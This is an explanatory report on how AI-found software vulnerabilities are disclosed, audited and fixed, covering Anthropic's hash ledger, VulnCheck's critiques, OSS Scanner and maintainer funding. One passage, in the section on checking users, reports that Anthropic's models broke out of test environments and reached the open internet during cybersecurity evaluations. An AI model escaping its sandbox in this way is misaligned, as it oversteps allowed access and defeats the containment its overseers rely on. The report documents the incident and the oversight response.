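Poireault (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that Akrites planned to start accepting automated reports in September. Robinson expected the system to handle far more reports and produce a few dozen to several hundred patches a day. At 100 a day, it would pass Athena's June total in three weeks. Akrites does not appear to have published a count of completed patches.

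Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, expects proof to come from public evidence of disclosures. Moussouris wanted Gold Eagle to record repair rates and times from the start, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had helped. Treasury's inspector general already audits how the department shares threat information under the 2015 law. Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury’s Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) came out in April and covers 2023 and 2024. On the same schedule, the first audit to cover Gold Eagle would appear in 2028.

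## Checking the claims with a public ledger

Outsiders have little way to check what the clearinghouses find, but Anthropic lets them check some of its own findings. Since May 22, 2026, it has kept a public ledger of flaws its models found in open-source software, including many it cannot describe yet because nobody has fixed them. For those, the ledger shows little more than a hash, a string of letters and digits calculated from the secret description. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and see whether the text has changed.

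Some critics doubted Anthropic's figures even after the ledger opened. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A reader replied that Schneier couldn't know that either without the missing data.

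### How the hash works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. Anthropic uses a standard one called SHA-3-512, which produces a 128-character string. Running it on the same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different one. There is no publicly known practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find a second file with the same string.

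According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each file has fields for the project, a title and description, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, and the severity ratings from Claude and from an outside security firm. Anthropic publishes the hash of this file and then reveals the finding in stages. Before Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Afterward, it adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic names the project and normally publishes the file.

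The hash gives attackers very little. An attacker could guess a description and test whether its hash matches, but the guess would have to reproduce Anthropic's exact wording, its identifier for the finding and the creation time to the second.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* is a typical entry. It concerns wolfSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt their connections. With one encryption method, the library reused a number meant to be used only once, which weakens the encryption. Anthropic logged the flaw on March 29. The security firm Calif judged it real and high in severity, and reported it on May 7. wolfSSL's maintainers acknowledged it and released a patch the same day, but rated its severity medium. Anthropic dates the hash to May 7 and the reveal to May 20.

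A reader can download the file and check that its hash matches the one in the ledger, but in this case a match would show fairly little. The file contains a title and a one-sentence description, but the fields for the location, technical details and reproduction steps are empty. The ledger also opened two days after the recorded reveal, so outsiders apparently never saw the hash before the description.

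Other entries have different gaps. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes a second wolfSSL flaw. Anthropic told the maintainers about it on March 26 but dates the hash to May 17, 52 days later. A third flaw, described in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, was critical and let attackers impersonate websites. Anthropic has revealed the report, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the hash yet because the company is withholding the hashed file, which mentions other flaws that are still secret.

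The dates come from Anthropic's records, and Anthropic says a date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider can rely only on the date of a copy saved by someone other than Anthropic. Anthropic also publishes a hash of each version of the whole dashboard, which helps anyone with an old copy notice later changes.

### What a match proves

A match proves that the revealed file is the one Anthropic hashed, so the company can't improve a vague report after someone else publishes the details, or quietly lower a severity rating that turned out to be wrong. For example, Claude rated the second wolfSSL flaw high, the maintainers rated it low, and the hashed file preserves Claude's original rating.

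A match can't show that Anthropic entered every finding. Garrity noticed in June, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that the ledger's first version left out the only flaw with a CVE in the original Glasswing announcement, though Anthropic's November dashboard includes it. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. The CVEs on the November dashboard don't include the HFS flaw that Horizon3 found with Mythos, which attackers have since exploited.

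A matching hash also doesn't show that a flaw is real or serious, because Anthropic can hash a mistaken report as easily as a correct one. If Anthropic edits a finding, the new version gets a new hash and the old hash stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. A dishonest company could post hashes of several versions and later reveal whichever version looked best. Readers would see that the others had been withdrawn, but if the company withdrew them before revealing their contents, readers couldn't tell an edit from a false alarm.

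Finally, the hash is the same no matter how many people have read the file, so it can't reveal whether Anthropic showed the file to a partner or a government agency, or whether a thief copied it.

### Deadlines and exceptions

The ledger is useful only if Anthropic opens the entries on time. Anthropic announced much shorter deadlines on November 16 in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). They apply to flaws Anthropic reports on or after January 1, 2027, while the old deadlines still apply to earlier reports.

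| | Reports before 2027 | Reports from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaws that attackers are exploiting | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait after a patch before full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Call in an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | After 30 days | After 15 days |

Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw on January 4. If there is no patch, it aims to publish details on February 3. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If the maintainer releases a patch on February 1, Anthropic would normally hold back the full technical details until March 3.

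Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lists other exceptions. The company can extend a deadline when a repair is unusually complex or the same weakness affects many projects. It generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who downgrades a flaw from high to medium gains 15 days. The new deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed. Garrity complained in June that the old deadlines were hard to determine because they had so many caveats, and most of those caveats remain.

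Anthropic shortened the deadlines because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It says it is seeing more rediscovery but does not publish a rate. The closest thing to a rate is in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which counted 18 revealed findings that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger then listed 202 fixed findings. Maintainers may have fixed some of the 18 by accident while rewriting code.

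Anthropic has missed its own deadlines too. By June 9, ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without being revealed, and 168 more were due within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were still overdue, without saying how many, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Waiting may well have protected users of unpatched software, but outsiders can't hold Anthropic to a deadline if it doesn't publish a reason for each extension.

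### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic's dashboard counts findings at each stage from discovery to repair. These are the totals for November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without the independent check | 3,225 |
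| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The patched share of reports, about 12%, is probably low partly because many were recent. In early September the ledger listed only about 2,300 findings as reported or fixed, although Anthropic may have sent some of the other reports before listing them.

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. That figure includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer won't fix, perhaps because an attacker could never reach the affected code. Anthropic counts them because a reviewing firm can tell whether a bug exists, but often only the maintainer knows whether it is new or worth fixing. The rate shows that Claude seldom invents bugs in the findings that firms review, but it doesn't measure how many new, important flaws the project has found. Anthropic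 calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

The rate also covers only 17% of the candidates. Anthropic prioritizes the most severe ones, so the rate could easily be worse among the rest. The 3,225 direct reports may include false positives, and according to VulnCheck, curl has already rejected 19 of 34. If half the direct reports were wrong, only about 68% of all reports would describe real bugs.

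Part of the recent improvement in the rate is unexplained. On August 26 the dashboard listed 5,008 reviewed findings and 4,576 valid ones, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), which leaves 432 rejected by the firms. By November the firms had reviewed 1,368 more findings, but the number of rejections had fallen to 367. At least 65 earlier rejections must have changed to valid or dropped out of the count. Anthropic doesn't mention this in its list of changes between updates.

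The table also raises a security concern. The firms have confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 have gone to maintainers after their review. Some of the others are duplicates, and Anthropic may have reported some directly, but it says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Anthropic and its contractors therefore know of many real flaws that the maintainers may not know about.

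### VulnCheck's count

Patrick Garrity has audited the ledger three times for VulnCheck. The latest, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), counted 7,349 entries on November 2. Of these, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419, which left 5,276. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) divides the remainder into 4,866 reported but not marked fixed, 193 not yet reported, and 217 fixed.

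Garrity calls 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings a "staggering failure". The comparison is unfair, because most of those findings have never reached a maintainer who could fix them. VulnCheck also describes all 7,349 entries as public, although most show only a hash, a status and severity ratings. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its post by advertising its products, which may explain the sharp tone.

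The larger discrepancy is between VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes and Anthropic's count of 629 patches. Anthropic's count includes any flaw patched after it was reported, even if the maintainer never replied. "Fixed" is a status in the ledger that Anthropic's glossary does not define. Cornelißen treats the 217 as a subset of the 629. If Anthropic marks a flaw as fixed only after the 45-day wait that follows a patch, that could explain part of the difference.

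That wait can't explain the whole gap, though. Garrity reported in a September audit that the dashboard already listed 421 patched findings. The 45-day wait for those findings would have ended by late October at the latest, but the ledger listed only 217 fixed findings in November, leaving about 200 unaccounted for. Anthropic may have extended some deadlines, reclassified some findings as duplicates or failed to update their status, but it does not appear to have explained the difference.

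The two counts agree much better on reports. Anthropic promised in May to publish a hash for every finding disclosed to a maintainer and still in its window. VulnCheck's 4,866 reported and 217 fixed findings add up to 5,083, four short of Anthropic's 5,087, so nearly every report now seems to have an entry. VulnCheck suspects that a software bug inflates the ledger's own count of disclosed findings, which EconoTimes gives as 5,087. A simpler explanation is that this count includes fixed findings.

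VulnCheck's strongest criticism concerns severity. Among the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In November, the outside firms' ratings matched Claude's exactly 88% of the time, so their review doesn't seem to correct much of the difference. Anthropic replies on the dashboard that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude can't see. Inflated ratings will do more damage from January, when they will also shorten a maintainer's deadline.

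Anthropic has corrected some of its figures. Three totals on its November dashboard were lower than in October because the company had found that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings. Poireault writes that Anthropic counted nearly 5,000 unverified direct reports in early October and 3,225 a month later. Maintainers had apparently spent time on well over a thousand duplicates from Anthropic. The company had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment on the VulnCheck audit when the magazine published its article.

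### Who checks the users

The ledger covers some of what the models found, but not who used them or for what purpose. The public depends mostly on the developers for that information. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the misuse cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and in that case someone tried to train another model on Claude's answers. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and it was investigating its own customers. A partner secretly keeping zero-days for later use would also look much like one searching for flaws to fix.

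Zorz (2026) reported in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* that Anthropic locked some users out in August after malicious software stole their login sessions. These were ordinary Claude accounts, and nothing in the report shows that the thieves reached a restricted model. Outsiders would find it harder to learn about the same kind of theft from an approved user, because no public rule seems to require Anthropic to announce it.

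Usage logs are the best evidence in such cases. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that after Anthropic's models broke out of test environments, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which the models had reached the open internet. It could do this only because it had kept the transcripts. However, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system the company introduced in September for business customers, which monitors automatically for misuse without retaining data. If investigators later learn of a new warning sign, they may have nothing from those customers to search.

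Anthropic also planned for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the test incidents independently (*Anthropic's Improving our alignment and security efforts (2026)*). That review covers how the models behaved in testing, not what customers do with them.

Since May, partners have been allowed to share their findings at their own discretion (Quartz, 2026), but no publicly known rule requires them to publish totals. The US government, by contrast, must publish a yearly count of the flaws it discloses. Access decisions are also hard to follow. In June, Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos kept their access to Mythos Preview after the export order, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. Outsiders learned this from press reports such as *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), not from a public record of who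 had access.

### The auditors due by December 31

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to let outsiders check some of their work. In September they signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On December 3 they agreed that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by January 31.

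Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline. The published milestones don't include a public report either. The AI companies hire their own auditors, as companies normally do for their accounts, but financial auditors work to detailed standards and the law requires listed companies to publish the results.

These audits may also be too narrow to cover decisions about vulnerabilities. The White House wants controls that stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would cover the incidents in testing, but not obviously who got Mythos, what they did with it or how long it took to report a confirmed flaw. The signatories have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must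 monitor, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), so there is still time to include these matters.

An auditor who wanted to check them would need at least the following records.

| Record | What it would let an auditor check |
|---|---|
| Every candidate finding, with a dated hash that someone outside the company holds | Whether the company left findings out of the ledger |
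| Each reviewer's verdict, and the reason for every later change or withdrawal | Whether the published share of valid findings is right |
| A log of everyone who opened an unpatched finding, including contractors and officials | Who knew about a flaw before its maintainer did |
| Applications for access, with the decisions, reasons and any government objections | Whether similar applicants got similar treatment |
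| Prompts and outputs from a sample of approved users, and the company's response to alerts | Whether users kept to their permitted work |
| Each partner's totals for flaws found, confirmed, reported and fixed | Whether early access led to repairs |

The auditor could check a random sample instead of reading everything. Outside firms have not reviewed 31,590 of Anthropic's candidates. If an auditor checked 200 of these at random and found that half were real, the share of real ones in the whole group would probably be between 43% and 57%. Outsiders would then know far more than they do now, and the check would take about 3% of the work the firms have already done.

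The application files and the partners' totals need not describe any unpatched flaw, so the companies could hand those over first.

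## Reaching under-resourced maintainers

An audit could show how many flaws AI companies report, but someone still has to fix them, and in open-source software that person often works for free. In a 2024 survey by the software company Tidelift, 60% of maintainers said they were unpaid. In 2026, AI companies and foundations offered maintainers free scans, engineers' time, credits for AI models and some money. The kind of help matters because most maintainers who have fallen behind need time more than another list of flaws.

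### Why correct reports pile up

Security reports to curl have increased even faster than OpenSSL's security mail, which rose about eightfold. In September 2025, curl received three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. In October 2026, it received about 10 a day for several days in a row, and Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026) that he had spent most of a week sorting them.

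In January 2026 curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports because so many were worthless AI text, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But AI models have improved, going from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities on one benchmark at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the early AI reports "appalling" but found Anthropic's, including the unreviewed ones, as good as those from people and sometimes better. He said a working exploit lets an engineer verify a report right away, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

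Assessing a report is only the start of the work. Curl's security team had seven experienced maintainers in 2025, and assessing one report took them from hours to several days. If the flaw is real, they agree on its severity with the person who reported it, write and test a patch, work out which release introduced the flaw and publish an advisory. Other researchers then run their own models on the fix to look for gaps and similar flaws, which can lead to more reports.

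Many of the flaws hardly matter. Models try combinations of curl's options that real applications are unlikely to use, and report whatever goes wrong. Curl's maintainers can't dismiss these reports, because if they refuse a CVE for a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and someone else will issue one, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

Since October 26, curl's maintainers have instead handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can help. Over 90% of recent submissions fall below high severity, so the project has given up embargoes for most of its flaws. Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. The maintainers accepted that risk because they were close to exhaustion.

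### How OSS Scanner works

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on October 8, 2026. The model for it was Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free service that since 2016 has fed malformed input to open-source programs to make them crash. OSS Scanner uses AI models, including Mythos, to look for vulnerabilities. A project goes through these steps:

1. A core maintainer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change, to a public list of projects that Anthropic keeps. It gives the location of the code, a contact address and a file of build instructions. The instructions have to cover everything the program needs, because the scan runs without internet access.
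2. Anthropic checks by hand that the applicant is a core maintainer, then decides whether the project is important enough. It looks at exposure to remote attacks, the number of users and dependent projects, and age, among other things. Brand-new projects usually don't qualify.
3. The maintainer can explain which inputs might come from an attacker, how to rate severity and what kind of patches would be useful.
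4. Models scan the code, and AI agents check the findings. Anthropic then emails a bundle of reports that no person has reviewed. Each one explains a suspected flaw and comes with a reproducer, a small test that triggers it. Some also include a patch.
5. Anthropic scans the project again at intervals that depend on demand and on how widely people use it. The maintainer can pause the scans or leave.

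A project that doesn't enroll still gets Anthropic's ordinary reports, which a person has confirmed. Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with the maintainer before sending many of them. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down in May, when a serious bug took about two weeks to fix on average. But these reports come slowly because reviewers have checked only a small share of the candidates. A maintainer can therefore wait for checked reports or take all the candidates at once and do the checking.

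Unchecked reports have no disclosure deadline. If Anthropic later confirms one by hand, a 90-day period may begin when it tells the maintainers. From January 2027, Anthropic's shorter limits would presumably apply instead. Anthropic therefore decides when the period starts, and until then a report of a serious flaw can sit unread in an inbox with nobody asking about it. Cornelißen (2026) raises this objection in *OSS Scanner*, but agrees that a deadline on unchecked findings would be unfair.

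He also dislikes the terms. Maintainers are responsible for checking every report and patch, while Anthropic caps its own liability at $1,000. They must keep reports secret until they have fixed the flaw, which fits badly with how some projects work. Curl published all its reports within days, and the rules of another enrolled project, radare2, call for publishing and fixing any known vulnerability within 24 hours. Neither project's maintainer mentions a complaint from Anthropic.

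Cornelißen mainly criticizes the service for helping those who need it least. The FAQ in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* supports this, describing the service as built for projects that already keep up with confirmed high- and critical-severity reports. A library that two people maintain in the evenings has to wait for the ordinary route. That restriction seems sensible, because several hundred unchecked reports would probably leave such a project worse off. It would be fairer if Anthropic's reviewers used the time the service saves them to help small projects, but the company does not appear to have promised that.

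### Why radare2 and curl had different experiences

Radare2 is a toolkit for taking programs apart to see how they work. It has more than a million lines of code, and one person, who writes under the name pancake, maintains most of it as a hobby. About two weeks after he applied to OSS Scanner, 372 reports arrived at one in the morning. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) says he could test every report and spotted no false positives.

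Curl's bundle arrived on November 5 with 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Its maintainers confirmed six of the first 34 as low-severity vulnerabilities, but Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they counted only five in the full set. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs. The remaining report proposed replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

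WolfSSL, the encryption library, makes a useful third case. One of its developers, Todd Ouska, is among the maintainers Anthropic quoted at the launch.

| | radare2 | curl | wolfSSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 372 | 45 | 74 |
| Reports that described a real problem | All, according to its maintainer | 41 (91%) | 72 (97%) |
| Accepted as vulnerabilities | No total published | 5 (11%) | 5 with CVEs (7%) |

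The results for radare2 and curl differ in large part because their maintainers judged the reports differently. Pancake checked whether the bugs were real. Stenberg's team also asked whether each bug could hurt anyone, and it had recently raised its standard for calling a bug a low-severity vulnerability. Judged only on whether the bugs were real, the scanner did well in all three projects. Judging by the wolfSSL figures, maintainers can be pleased with the reports they receive even when very few become CVEs.

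Radare2 still had about eight times as many findings as curl, and a difference in standards doesn't explain that. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. On August 24 Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find anything more in it and that OpenAI's tool had returned an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that the security company Aisle, which sells the tool it used, then sent curl 29 reports, six of which became CVEs. But pancake had also fixed everything that OpenAI's models found in radare2 earlier in the year, so previous AI scans can't fully explain the gap either.

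How the programs are used probably matters too. People open suspicious files with radare2, so a file that crashes it is a plausible attack. Many of curl's flaws appear only if a programmer calls it in an odd way. Pancake also thought the detailed instructions he wrote for the scanner helped a lot. The best test would be to have one group of reviewers judge a sample from both projects by the same rules.

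The scanner may be better than the November batch suggests. Before curl enrolled, it had found what Stenberg called "one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years". But he also wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stay so trivial.

### What 372 reports cost in hours

If each radare2 report takes two hours to check, fix and write up, the 372 reports would need 744 hours, or about 19 weeks of full-time work. A volunteer with five hours a week would need nearly three years. These estimates depend heavily on the time per report, so the table also shows a much faster and a much slower rate.

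| Time per report | Total | At 40 hours a week | At 5 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 74 hours | 2 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 2 hours | 744 hours | 19 weeks | 149 weeks |
| 8 hours | 2,976 hours | 74 weeks | 595 weeks |

At first, pancake fixed flaws at roughly the 12-minute rate. His employer, the security company NowSecure, agreed to give him a couple of weeks to work on them, and he fixed about 200 in four days with the help of AI coding agents. That comes to 12 minutes each if he worked ten hours a day. Two hours per flaw looks too pessimistic for a skilled maintainer who has good tools and time off from other work.

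After those four days, pancake and his agents looked for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code, and the 372 reports grew into roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a redesign. He found that writing advisories at this volume was so much work that he built a separate tool for it. Even with several people working on its much smaller bundle, curl still had 11 of the 41 real problems open 13 days after the email came.

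The proposed patches saved less time than one might hope. Pancake often had to rework them because they treated a symptom, ignored a design decision or left the same bug in nearby code. Stenberg received a few that were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read an overlong report and write the fix. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), a podcast episode, discusses a study with a similarly discouraging result. Merging such patches unread would save a maintainer many hours but could easily leave the software exposed.

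### Help that includes people

The security consultancy Trail of Bits and OpenAI run Patch the Planet, a program that sends engineers to work with maintainers. The engineers search the code with models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, discard the false alarms, and write patches. In the first week they submitted 64 pull requests and filed 51 issues across 19 projects, including curl, Python and Go. Maintainers had already merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*. These totals exclude the reports sent through private channels.

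More than half of the pull requests were therefore in use almost at once, whereas in early November Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. The comparison makes Patch the Planet look better than it should, because many of its pull requests added tests, features or general improvements rather than fixing vulnerabilities. Those additions can still help a tired maintainer. On python.org, for example, the engineers added an automatic check for insecure build scripts and fixed everything it flagged.

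This kind of help takes a lot of engineers' time. Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers for that week. If 24 of them each worked 40 hours, each public pull request or issue took about eight hours, or somewhat less once the private work is counted. More than 30 projects had joined by then and others were waiting, but Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 projects.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, an update from October 21, describes a two-month effort to repair the critical flaws in PHP, one of which Calif had found through the program. PHP's maintainers led the repairs, while outside companies helped with research, technical support and coordination. That is a valuable result for one very widely used project, but there seems to be no newer total of merged patches for the whole program. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72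 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with people reviewing each patch before submission.

A foundation can also do some of the work for many projects at once. In August the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, scanned 230 of its code repositories in three days with Mythos 5. Before that, 75 project committees had written threat models, which describe what an attacker might control and which risks the project has already accepted. The foundation's security staff reviewed every one. Scans with a threat model cost about a fifth less and produced fewer findings that the project would consider irrelevant, according to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*.

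The staff then ranked the reports by how people use the software, so that volunteers would not spend time on severe flaws in code that nobody uses. Trail of Bits similarly found that good security documentation from one Python cryptography project greatly reduced false positives. A threat model takes volunteers some time to write, but it helps with every later scan, whichever company runs it. The foundation had not published the number of flaws found or fixed when it described the project.

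### Donations, credits and public funds

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic donated $4 million directly to open-source security organizations. In August it added a $35 million fund that pays out only in Claude credits. Anthropic intends the credits for organizations that help maintainers, which would use them to patch live vulnerabilities, automate scanning and repair, or make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants.

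Credits can pay for finding duplicates, testing patches and drafting fixes, but they can't pay a maintainer's rent or free up time to decide whether a fix is right. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) observes that credits help projects that already have people to use them. Pancake, for example, could use them because his employer had agreed to give him time for the repairs.

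As a rough estimate, if an engineer costs $75 an hour and each of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by early November takes eight hours to handle, handling them all would take about 40,700 hours and cost $3.1 million. That is less than the $4 million in donations and under a tenth of the value of the credits. In practice the donations would not clear the backlog that easily, because the recipients have other uses for the money, and a newly hired engineer doesn't know the code and needs a maintainer's permission to change it. Still, the shortage of paid labor looks small enough for the large AI companies to do much more about it.

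GitHub, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google and OpenAI together committed $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, the Linux Foundation's security initiative, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. Part of Anthropic's share may overlap with its $4 million. Alpha-Omega supplied the tool that Apache's projects used to write their threat models. If the $12.5 million were split equally among the 680 projects with reports from Anthropic, each would get about $18,000, or roughly six weeks of an engineer's time at $75 an hour. Spending it on shared staff would probably achieve more.

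Public funds can pay for work that doesn't involve any particular company's model. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as a fund in 2022, contracts with developers to maintain widely used open-source software, and curl was among the first projects it supported. Because developers have to apply and agree on the work in advance, these contracts suit long-term maintenance better than a sudden delivery of several hundred reports. A public fund could prepare for such emergencies by keeping a few engineers on contract. Governments have also added to maintainers' work. According to The Next Web, the EU's reporting duty covers organizations that act as stewards of open-source projects, although they are exempt from penalties.

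### Projects that these programs miss

Christopher Robinson of Akrites estimates that between 16% and 40% of open-source projects are abandoned, retired or being wound down but still in use. These projects can't enroll in OSS Scanner because only a core maintainer may apply, and Patch the Planet also needs a maintainer to work with. When nobody answers an ordinary report from Anthropic, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator and then publish the flaw on the normal schedule. Users would then learn that they should stop using the software, but attackers would also learn about the flaw, and it might never be fixed.

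Akrites has promised to act as maintainer in such cases, and Robinson is looking for people to take over abandoned projects. A new maintainer needs careful vetting. In 2024, XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, turned out to contain a back door. A contributor had hidden it there after spending about two years winning the trust of the tool's overworked maintainer. Money is more useful than credits here because it can pay a known organization to take responsibility for the code.

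None of these programs appears to publish where its maintainers live, so it is hard to tell how well they reach people outside rich countries. OSS Scanner sends its reports by email, so recipients don't need a Mythos account, which is an advantage over programs that grant access to a model. Anthropic's listed selection factors also concern the project, not the maintainer's nationality. But they include popularity on code-sharing sites, and a records program might score badly on that even if many clinics in a few poor countries depend on it.

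Such a maintainer may also have no employer willing to give them two weeks for repairs, and a paid coding agent costs a larger share of a low income. Cash would help a great deal, because $1,500 pays for 100 hours of a local developer's time at $15 an hour, compared with 20 hours at the $75 rate. But the donor may have trouble getting the money to that person where banks or sanctions block payments.

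Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, disagrees with people who want maintainers to refuse all AI reports. He says the reports are typically accurate, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI tool found it leaves users exposed. He also notes that some of curl's developers sell support for it, so they are contractually obliged to provide secure releases. An unpaid maintainer usually has no such obligation and may reasonably refuse the reports.

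If a maintainer refuses a report, the flaw remains, and someone else can find it or Anthropic can publish it under its policy. If the maintainer mainly objects to long machine-written text, an engineer who has confirmed the flaw can send a short report in their own words. That won't satisfy a maintainer who objects to any use of AI, so the companies that distribute the software may have to patch their own copies. Curl now limits part of its workload by allowing each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they used AI to write them.
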